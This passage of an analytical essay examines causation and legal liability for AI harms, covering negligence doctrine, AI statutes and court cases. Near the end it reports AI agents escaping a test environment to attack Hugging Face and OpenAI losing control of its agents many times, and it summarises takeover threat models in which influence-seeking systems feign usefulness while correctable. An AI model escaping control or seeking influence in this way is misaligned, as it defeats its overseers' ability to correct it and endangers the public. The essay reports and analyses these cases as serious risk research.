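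Thompson still thought individuals were responsible when many people contributed, and he wanted to judge each official by what that person had done and known. This works well if a few of the contributors were careless and records show it. It helps much less with diffuse causation, where everyone acted reasonably, because an investigator could examine every contribution and find nothing to blame. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility does not solve this problem, because it measures how much an outcome depended on someone, not whether they did anything wrong.

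### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. If a machine changes its own behaviour through learning, its maker and operator may be unable to predict or control it. Matthias concluded that it would then be unjust to hold them responsible, and the machine cannot be responsible either.

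This kind of gap can occur in a chain with a single link. The Tempe car's software kept changing its label for the pedestrian, and it may be that no engineer could have predicted that sequence. The gap comes from the machine's unpredictability, but a long chain can add the unpredictability of everyone who reacts to the machine.

The researchers who ran the bank experiments see their results as evidence against the gap, because participants kept blaming humans for what the AI decided. This objection is weak because Matthias was asking who deserves blame, and people can blame someone unfairly. The developer in the experiments had also ignored its tests or failed to do them properly, so it was at fault on almost any view. A fairer experiment would involve a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution.

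A better reply to Matthias is that a developer who cannot predict what a system will do may still know that it is unpredictable, and can choose not to release it. People can blame the developer for taking that risk without claiming that it should have foreseen a particular hack or crash. This narrows the gap considerably but does not close it, because sometimes the risk was worth taking and the harm was bad luck.

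### Moral crumple zones

Matthias worried that nobody could fairly take the blame, but in the cases the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes, the wrong person takes it. The human closest to an automated system is blamed for its failure, despite having had little control over it. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, because the human protects the technology and the company behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

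This can happen in very short chains, such as the one in Tempe. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Yet Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking, programmed the one-second delay and removed the second operator.

The operator deserved some blame, because she was looking at her phone and an attentive driver could have stopped in time, but it was a mistake to treat her failure as the whole explanation. If she had been watching the road and the car had handed her control 0.2 seconds before impact, it would have been a mistake to blame her at all, even though the causal chain would have been just as short and easy to trace. People with good evidence about causes can still assign blame unfairly.

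The bank experiments give mixed evidence on how readily people make this mistake. Participants blamed a human more than an AI for the same act, and partly blamed Brown for a passing remark. But when they learnt that the developer had skipped proper testing, they rated the developer's blame at 82 and Brown's at 36, even though Brown had left the AI unsupervised.

The participants learnt about the user and the developer at the same time, which is unusual in a real accident. Within days of the Tempe crash, the public could watch a video of the operator looking down. The NTSB published its full account of Uber's decisions twenty months after the crash. People may blame the nearest human partly because evidence about that person arrives first.

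### Assigning responsibility in advance

One way to deal with all three problems is to decide who will answer for a system before anything goes wrong. A ship's captain, for example, answers for what happens on board, including the crew's mistakes. People seem to accept similar reasoning about owners. In the experiments reported in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, participants never blamed property that could act for itself more than they blamed its owner.

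In the insulin example, the hospital could make one senior doctor responsible for checking that the pump and the nurses cannot together give too much insulin, and could agree to compensate any patient who is harmed. After a double dose, the family would know whom to ask for an explanation and who would pay, without having to prove whether the AI, the chart or the nurse's delay was at fault. The hospital would also have a reason to fix the problem before anyone is harmed.

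This only works if the role is fair. Porter and colleagues propose that a role's duties should be clear, suit the circumstances, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with the person's other duties. They give the example of a driver who is expected to take over from a car instantly, which nobody can do.

By these criteria, the operator's role in Tempe was questionable before the crash. Her duty to watch the road was clear enough, but Uber had also given her a second person's job and expected her to stay alert on a familiar route with little supervision. An outsider could have made these criticisms without knowing about the crash, which is an advantage of judging roles instead of tracing causes.

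Assigning responsibility by role can still produce unfair results. A company could appoint a "responsible person" who has no power to change the system, making that person a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures they could not control. The risk is smaller if the role carries a duty to explain and compensate, and if it belongs to an organisation that profits from the system and can insure itself. Even then, the organisation may have to pay for harm it could not have prevented. This may be an acceptable way to share losses, but it would be wrong to treat the payment as proof of guilt.

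Assigning roles also does not remove the need to find causes. Porter and colleagues treat being a cause as necessary for both moral responsibility and legal liability. An organisation that agrees to answer for a whole system makes the causal question easier, because the victim only has to connect the harm to the system rather than to a particular part of it. This helps the patient's family a great deal but does little for the young jobseeker, who cannot even show that AI kept her out of a job. In the nuclear sketch, each government can make somebody responsible for its own weapons and surveillance, but nobody's role covers the fear that each side creates in the other.

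## Where the law cuts the chain

When one person is hurt and another denies owing anything, a judge or jury must decide how far back along the causal chain responsibility goes. In negligence cases, where people seek compensation from someone whose carelessness injured them, American and English courts do this in two stages.

Courts begin with cause in fact, for which the claimant normally has to show that the harm probably would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. But-for causes go back indefinitely, so on this test alone, a bandit who spared Hitler's ancestor would have helped to cause the Second World War. Courts therefore also require proximate cause, a connection close enough to make liability fair. This usually depends on whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have foreseen harm of the same general kind.

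The classic case on other people's choices is *Scott v. Shepherd* (England, 1773). Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a crowded market, where it landed on a stall. A man named Willis threw it away to protect himself and the goods. It landed on the stall of a man named Ryal, who did the same. It then hit Scott in the face and exploded, and he lost an eye. A majority of the judges held Shepherd liable, although two other people had thrown the firework after him. The chief justice reasoned that Willis and Ryal had acted to save themselves and not as free agents.

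In law, an intervening act is a later event or choice that may end an earlier person's liability. A natural reaction to danger rarely does so, but a deliberate wrong that nobody could have foreseen often does. If Ryal had recognised Scott as an enemy and aimed at his face, Shepherd might well have escaped liability, even with the same number of throws in the chain.

In physical chains too, proximate cause depends on more than the number of links. It is partly a judgement about how much liability anyone can bear. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) cites a 1938 New York case in which a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which later fell and killed a bystander while workers were removing the taxi. The court held that this death was foreseeable. Yet in 1866 New York's highest court had refused to make a railway pay for a house that burned down after a fire spread from the railway's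 own woodshed, even though it is unsurprising for a fire to spread that way. The judges feared that careless people would otherwise have to pay for whole burning cities, for which "no private fortune would be adequate".

### When nobody could predict the machine

Abungu imagines a hospital where an AI agent that schedules operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The family's lawyers would describe the risk broadly and say that an agent that ranks patients may obviously rank one wrongly. The developer's lawyers would describe it narrowly and say that nobody could have predicted this mistake with this hospital's data. Both descriptions are accurate, and the result may depend on which one the court adopts.

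The family could lose before a jury hears the case. A US negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, cause in fact, proximate cause and an injury. Juries usually decide breach and proximate cause, but a judge decides whether there was a duty, and in most states that depends partly on foreseeability. In the best-known example, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally made a package of fireworks fall and explode, which injured a woman some distance away. The court held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen a danger to her. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have since stopped considering foreseeability when they decide whether there was a duty. New York judges still examine the particular facts, so one might dismiss the family's claim.

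Abungu argues that judges deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care should treat any personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) as part of one broad, foreseeable category of harm. A jury would still decide whether the developer had been careful enough and whether the particular harm was a foreseeable result. His main reason is that developers choose to build opaque, independent systems for better performance, so they should not benefit from the unpredictability they created.

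He suggests that developers could have used more transparent methods, such as simple decision trees. This is unconvincing for general-purpose agents, because no decision tree can do their work. The realistic alternative is to withhold the agent or release it for fewer uses. That still leaves developers with a choice, which supports his conclusion almost as well.

The proposal would get more claims to a jury, but it would not extend liability further along a causal chain. Abungu leaves the proximate cause requirement unchanged and notes that claims can fail on it if the harm came about through an unexpected series of events. He also limits the new category to personal injury, so it would not help a young person who lost a job opportunity.

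*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) objects that a broad view of foreseeability establishes that somebody owed a duty but does not divide the fault between user and developer. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would have courts read the log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. This should be easier than finding the decisive error in a failed task, because the court compares each step with an instruction and does not have to work out what would have happened otherwise. It will still be hard when the instruction was vague.

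Under California's AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability just by saying that the system acted autonomously. The system's own decision therefore can't count as an intervening act the way a criminal's decision might. The company can still argue that the system did not cause the harm or that the harm was unforeseeable.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, covers accidental harms in its 2026 statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which does not bind judges. The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises the statement's view that the but-for test will often remain workable. The test is harder to apply when nobody kept the evidence needed to show what would have happened otherwise. A court could then draw inferences against a company that failed to keep records,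 or accept simulations that compare different inputs or safeguards, much as investigators did after the Tempe crash.

The taskforce treats human and machine choices differently. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, it thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer should have prevented the misuse. If the system does the same damage autonomously, the developer could be liable unless the harm was unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that, as a general principle, a developer is more likely to be liable the less human input its system needs. But according to A&O Shearman, the taskforce also accepts that courts may struggle to impose liability for highly autonomous systems without developing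 the law. When a system acts autonomously, there is no human choice that might break the chain of causation, but the particular harm is also harder to foresee.

In many long causal chains, English law would probably not hold the company that built a general-purpose model liable. The taskforce thinks such a company is unlikely to owe a duty to people harmed by an unforeseeable use of its model, because the model has so many uses. The firms that build or deploy applications based on the model would more often be liable. The taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some buyers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of an AI model could do far more damage.

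### One crash and one childhood

Two American verdicts show how juries handle a short chain and a much longer one.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car drove through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the claimants, who had data from the car, argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blamed McGee alone, because he was not looking and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

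In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The jury evidently did not think his inattention broke the chain, even though it came after Tesla's design decisions and immediately before the crash. That some drivers will trust an automated system too much is among the most predictable results of selling one. Tesla said it would appeal, and the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

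The other case concerned Kaley, a 20-year-old woman whom court papers call KGM. She said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, became addicted to them, and suffered depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts as a result. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that Kaley testified she spent all day on social media, got a "rush" from likes and notifications, and had none of the feelings associated with her body dysmorphia before she used the platforms and their beauty filters. A therapist who treated her in 2019 said that activity on the platforms could "make or break her mood".

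The companies pointed instead to Kaley's family history, her troubles at home and school, and her learning disabilities. Meta said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. The companies' lawyers also argued that she had turned to the platforms to cope with problems she already had, but even if so, the apps could then have made those problems worse.

The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, and at one point told the judge they were struggling to agree about one of the companies. On 25 March 2026 they found both companies liable, though not unanimously (a California civil verdict needs nine of twelve votes).

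| | *Benavides v. Tesla* | KGM case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A death and a serious injury | Years of mental illness |
| Time from the machine's action to the harm | Seconds | Months or years |
| Main rival cause | The driver | Family, school and earlier problems |
| Division of responsibility | Driver 67%, Tesla 33% | Meta 70%, YouTube 30% |
| Compensation | $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million | $3 million |
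| Punitive damages | $200 million | $3 million |

Kaley's lawyers did not have to show that the platforms were the only or even the main cause of her illness. The jury found that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). California's standard jury instructions define this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is "more than a remote or trivial factor". Meta could therefore lose the case even if it was right in its main public defence, that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

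The law's wording may also have led jurors to discount distant causes. In 1991, California's supreme court told judges to stop giving juries an older instruction on "proximate cause", partly because jurors could take "proximate" to mean nearest in time or space. Jurors who read it that way would favour the most recent event in a chain, whatever its importance.

The jury also had individual evidence that population studies lack, including accounts from Kaley and people who had treated her. Few people other than Kaley made choices along the causal chain. She was a child using the products much as their designers intended, and a court would not readily treat a child's predictable reaction to a product as an intervening act.

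Other people had posted the videos and pictures she saw, and Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains that the claimants avoided this protection by focusing on design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. This also simplified the causal chain, because the companies had designed those features themselves. The jury found that the companies knew their platforms could harm minors and had not warned users adequately, which made it hard to call the harm unforeseeable.

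Kaley's case shows that a jury can connect a product to harm that developed over years, but it is weaker evidence that the product caused the harm. In June 2026 the judge refused to set aside the verdict or order a new trial, and in July both companies filed notices of appeal. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and claimants with less evidence about their own lives may do worse.

A New Mexico jury had taken only a day to order Meta to pay $375 million for breaking state law in ways that endangered children. The state sought penalties, not compensation for one child's illness, so the jurors did not have to separate Meta's contribution from everything else in a child's life.

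### What the statutes count

Legislators can avoid some disputes about causation by listing in advance the harms that count. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to plan for catastrophic risks and report certain incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

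"Materially contribute" is a broad test of causation, and it covers a model that helps a terrorist who then makes his own decisions. The "single incident" requirement is much stricter. If a chatbot worsens the depression of 10,000 people, one at a time over several years, that may count as 10,000 incidents, each too small to qualify.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a rule on intervening acts that came close to summarizing proximate cause. Harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

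New York appears to have dropped that rule, which was part of the definition of "critical harm" in the act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. She and the bill's sponsor agreed to replace much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. That definition does not contain the rule. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start of enforcement.

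The EU's AI Act covers harms further along a causal chain. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. These are death or serious harm to the health of even one person, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. But the chain must start with an incident or malfunction, and the duty to report applies mainly to systems the act classes as high-risk. The provider must report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, so a harm that nobody has connected to the system may go unreported.

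The table applies these definitions to several harms, some of them from earlier examples.

| Harm | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's cyberattack destroys $2 billion of property | Covered | Covered if the agent is a system with a reporting duty |
| A doctor relies on a misread scan and one patient dies | Not covered, too few victims | Covered |
| A chatbot gradually worsens many users' depression | Not covered, no single incident | Doubtful, because there may be no identifiable incident and the chatbot may not be high-risk |
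| Firms that adopt AI hire fewer young people | Not covered, no listed harm | Not covered, no malfunction or listed harm |
| Better submarine tracking leads to a nuclear war | Not covered unless a model does one of the three listed things | Not covered, because the act exempts military systems |

The case in the last row would kill the most people, and none of these laws would apply to it. This may be reasonable, because a company could hardly report an "incident" when its product had done nothing unusual. But a government that relied on such reports to learn about AI's harms would hear mostly about those with short causal chains.

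These laws also do little for victims. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are about planning and disclosure. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's point that the AI Act does not deal with liability under private law.

### Making causation easier to prove

Courts have sometimes helped claimants who could prove that they had been wronged but not by whom. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired in a companion's direction, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show which hunter had fired it. California's supreme court required each hunter to prove that he had not, since otherwise both would have escaped liability. Abungu uses this decision to argue that courts can shift the burden of proof when a defendant's conduct has made proof difficult.

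The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed tumours many years after her mother took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not discover which one had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would be liable for her damages in proportion to its market share, unless it could show that it had not made the pills.

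Under this market-share liability, a company can pay the right total even when it pays the wrong amount in every individual case. Suppose DES injured 1,000 women, each with losses of $1 million, and one company sold 30% of the pills. It would pay each woman $300,000, or $300 million in total, which is the cost of the 300 injuries its pills probably caused.

Market-share liability worked for DES because the companies made the drug to the same formula, so their pills were equally dangerous. AI models differ in how they behave and how carefully their makers test them. Sindell also knew that DES had harmed her, whereas the young jobseeker does not know whether AI affected her at all.

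English judges made a comparable exception in *Fairchild* (2002). Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and scientists could not establish which exposure had caused a worker's cancer. The court held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. The UK taskforce mentions this as one approach to AI harms whose cause cannot be proved, but A&O Shearman notes that courts have used it only for personal injury. According to Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law*, the final statement also discusses a separate principle, material contribution to the damage itself.

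The EU has written presumptions into legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but in some circumstances the court has to presume part of this:

- It presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
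- It presumes the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for AI, because few patients could explain what went wrong inside a neural network. The directive's preamble gives this difficulty as an example, along with the difficulty of proving a link between a medicine and a later illness.

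The directive also prevents a company from using someone else's mistake to reduce what it owes. If defective software misreads a scan and a careless doctor relies on it, the patient can claim the full amount from the software's maker. The maker may then try to recover some of it from the doctor.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive mainly limits claims by type of harm and by delay. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not the loss of a career. Claims normally expire 10 years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A claim for a disease that took 30 years to develop, as lung cancer often does in smokers, would be too late.

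A second proposal, the European Commission's AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault. The Commission put it forward in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, after concluding that governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree. Under the directive's main presumption, once a defendant's fault was proven, a court would have assumed that it led to the AI system's output if that connection was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the harm. The presumption would therefore have helped the heart patient's family, but not someone whose difficulty lay in the years of human decisions that followed the output.

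Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Under the new EU directive, for example, a company is liable for a defective product however careful it was. In Britain, A&O Shearman says, strict liability for products generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical object such as a car. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, plans to review this. Strict liability helps when no one can tell whether a developer was negligent, but it still requires a causal link, so it helps least when the main problem is tracing a long causal chain.

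### The case against stretching liability

If courts make causation easier to prove, some defendants will pay for harm they did not cause, and they can overpay greatly when the effect is weak. Suppose a product raises the risk of an illness by 20%, so that it causes about one in six of the illnesses among its users. If a court presumed causation in every case, the company would pay six times the damage it had done. Under the ordinary standard of proof it would pay nothing, because no single user could show that the product probably caused their illness.

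Proportional payments, as in *Sindell*, would make the total paid roughly equal to the harm the product caused. But each sick user would get only a sixth of her losses, and most of the money would go to people the product had not hurt. In the French hiring example, AI caused about 2% of rejections, so presuming causation for every rejected applicant would make AI companies pay more than forty times the losses they caused.

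Abungu discusses an objection by the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating that people cannot take precautions against harms they cannot foresee, so liability for such harms will not make anyone more careful. He replies that liability could still encourage general precautions, such as using more transparent systems, and help victims get compensation. The reply works best for a developer that can choose what to release. It is weaker for a small firm that buys a model it cannot inspect or change.

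Liability can also discourage the behaviour it is supposed to encourage. The UK taskforce suggests that a developer may be more likely to owe a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks, which could seem a reason not to issue them. A&O Shearman thinks the danger of leaving a known fault in place will usually matter more. A company might also avoid studying the long-term effects of its product, because in the KGM case knowledge of the risk counted against the defendants. A court can reduce that temptation somewhat by drawing conclusions from missing records, but only if it can tell that the company should have studied those effects.

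Some courts have refused to extend old rules to new products. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over the opioid crisis. The state had relied on public nuisance, a wrong that traditionally covers harms such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. Doctors, pharmacists, patients and often drug dealers stood between the company and an overdose. The judges objected that the company did not control its drugs after selling them, and that the state's theory could make almost any manufacturer liable for social problems.

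These are good reasons to reserve strong presumptions for cases where a product probably caused harm and the missing evidence is technical. Governments can still deal with weak or widely spread effects through taxes, compensation funds or regulation.

### California's case against OpenAI

A state can sometimes sue without proving that anyone in particular suffered harm. California did this on 16 November 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment in July and attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attack appears to fall far short of SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or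 $1 billion in damage, and the complaint's title page cites two older laws instead.

The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. Under this law, the attorney general, unlike a private claimant, does not have to prove that a customer believed a misleading statement and lost money because of it.

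The other claim is public nuisance. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the argument that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. Under this claim the danger itself is the harm, so the state has to connect OpenAI's testing to that danger, but not to a future power cut or a particular hospital patient. It can therefore sue while those later harms are still only possible.

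This approach has worked in California for an older hazard, lead paint. In 2017, an appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies that had promoted the paint for use inside homes before 1951, although they knew it was dangerous. Builders, painters and generations of owners had made decisions since then, but the paint was still on the walls. The state had to show that the companies' promotion was a substantial factor in creating the hazard, but it did not have to trace the paint to each poisoned child. The court limited the judgment to homes built before 1951 because the evidence of promotion did not extend past that point.

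California's complaint nevertheless uses the language of proximate cause. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI described the attack as a "warning shot" and as evidence of what capable agents can now do. That description makes the attack sound new, but the state in effect replies that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. As in the hospital example, one side describes the risk broadly and the other narrowly. OpenAI probably could not have predicted the route its agents took, but an isolated test environment is meant to stop agents with hacking skills from escaping.

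OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe only $400,000 in penalties, though the court could count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than a penalty of that size.

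Florida has more to prove. Its June 2026 lawsuit over ChatGPT's effects on users claims negligence and strict liability as well as public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). For the negligence and strict liability claims, the state will have to connect the product to actual injuries.

Private groups can sue under the same Unfair Competition Law as the state, but since 2004 they have been able to do so only if they lost money or property because of the conduct they complain about. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations ask a California court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, citing the same July attack and other incidents. They must therefore show a causal chain from the companies' conduct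 to their own losses.

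## What the difference means for catastrophic risk from AI

Lawsuits and incident reports come after a harm, which is too late if the harm is a nuclear war, so governments and researchers have to decide in advance which routes to catastrophe to guard against. Some routes are short and easy to picture, while others involve decades of changes in work, politics and trust.

### A launch on a false warning

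On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to pass the warning to his superiors. He suspected a false alarm and waited for other evidence of an attack, but none came. The system had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missiles.

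If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors or the country's leaders might still have held back. The chain from the false warning to a war therefore had about three steps, and it could have finished in less than an hour. An AI system that interpreted satellite data could start the same chain with one wrong output.

Safeguards against launching on a false warning are fairly easy to identify. A government can require confirmation from a different kind of sensor, such as ground radar, which sunlight on clouds cannot trigger, and forbid any automatic link between a warning and a launch. Engineers can test these safeguards by feeding in false warnings during an exercise. They should also check that years of reliable warnings do not make the officer on duty less watchful, as probably happened to the Tempe operator.

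The probability of such a war is much harder to estimate. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and none has launched one on a false warning. By the rule of three, 77 years without a failure puts the risk below about 4% a year, if it has stayed constant. A risk of 1% a year would have produced the same record 46% of the time, and a risk of 0.01% a year would have done so 99% of the time, so the record hardly helps to choose between them. A second sensor is useful at either level of risk, but a 1% annual risk implies a 63% chance of war over the next hundred years, while a 0.01% annual risk implies a 1% chance.

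### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a slow, two-part route to an AI catastrophe. He argued that such a catastrophe would probably not begin with a malicious system taking its makers by surprise.

The first part concerns goals that are easy to measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than actual crimes. Machine learning helps people pursue the measurable goal, because a system can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever works. This may reduce crime at first, but later the system may lower the figures by discouraging complaints or hiding police failures. People notice and choose better measures, but as the systems become more complex, people need automated help to correct them, and that help is also aimed at measurable goals. Eventually human reasoning cannot compete with these systems,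 and people lose the ability to steer society. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

In the second part, training also produces systems that seek influence. Developers would struggle to remove them, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. These systems make themselves useful while people can still correct them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off many automated failures at once, and society cannot recover. Christiano warned that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the danger.

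There is some evidence for the beginning of the first part. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, looking for those that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not reflect their own values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of positive ratings than average. A developer who trained a model on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Christiano described this kind of gap between a measure and its purpose.

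The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers could not follow users after a conversation ended. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though the mix of people who give ratings may have changed.

The second part has less support. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can work together outside the limits their developers set, but it did not show that the agents involved were seeking lasting influence. The last step, in which people can no longer correct the systems, is conjecture in both parts. Christiano expected people to avoid catastrophe.

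In a reply, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the slow stage would last. He argued that people who still had reasonably trustworthy AI would use it to repair the damage, and that people who had lost that ability would soon lose control altogether. Christiano agreed that the stage might look brief to an onlooker, perhaps lasting only from 2048 to 2049. If so, the causal chain would have many links but very little delay, and people would have little time to study any one link.

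### Harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, usually caused by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions from different AI systems weaken society over time, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

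She illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments cannot cooperate because each is dealing with its own crisis. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

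Several of the early harms have already happened. Kasirzadeh cites spyware used against opposition politicians in Greece and activists in Poland. How such harms would combine is conjecture, and so is the claim that recovery would be impossible. Past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That supports the idea that a shock can spread fast, but most of those economies recovered, so the pandemic is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent.

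Bales (2025) examines a similar route in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, dividing it into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm; the harms will interact, so that together they are much worse than the sum of their separate effects; and the total will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals and a campaign of false medical advice would each kill 100 people if they happened separately. If they happened together and killed 500, because patients no longer knew which instructions to trust, the interaction would account for 300 of the deaths.

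The first claim has the most evidence, though some of it comes from harms that did not involve AI, such as the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's health service £92 million. In support of the second, Bales argues that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with others. Inequality can cause unrest, emergencies use up staff and money, and rich people who can protect themselves may see little reason to act. COVID-19 supports part of this, because at its peak it left British hospitals with little capacity for anything else. Bales calls any argument for the third claim speculative.

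He also deliberately leaves out AI's benefits and interactions that would reduce harm, such as a serious accident that leads to better regulation. This is reasonable for studying how things could go badly wrong, but it means his argument can show that such a catastrophe is plausible, not how likely it is.

### Losing influence without losing a fight

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a catastrophe that could happen without a collapse or a hostile machine. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people both because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these institutions cannot function without human work. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them, and it cannot mistreat people too badly if its soldiers might refuse to obey. If AI does the work and the policing, people lose the protection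 that came from being needed, even if every system does what its owner asked.

| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI replaces much human work | Firms in the US and France hire fewer young people for exposed jobs, but AI's share of the effect is uncertain |
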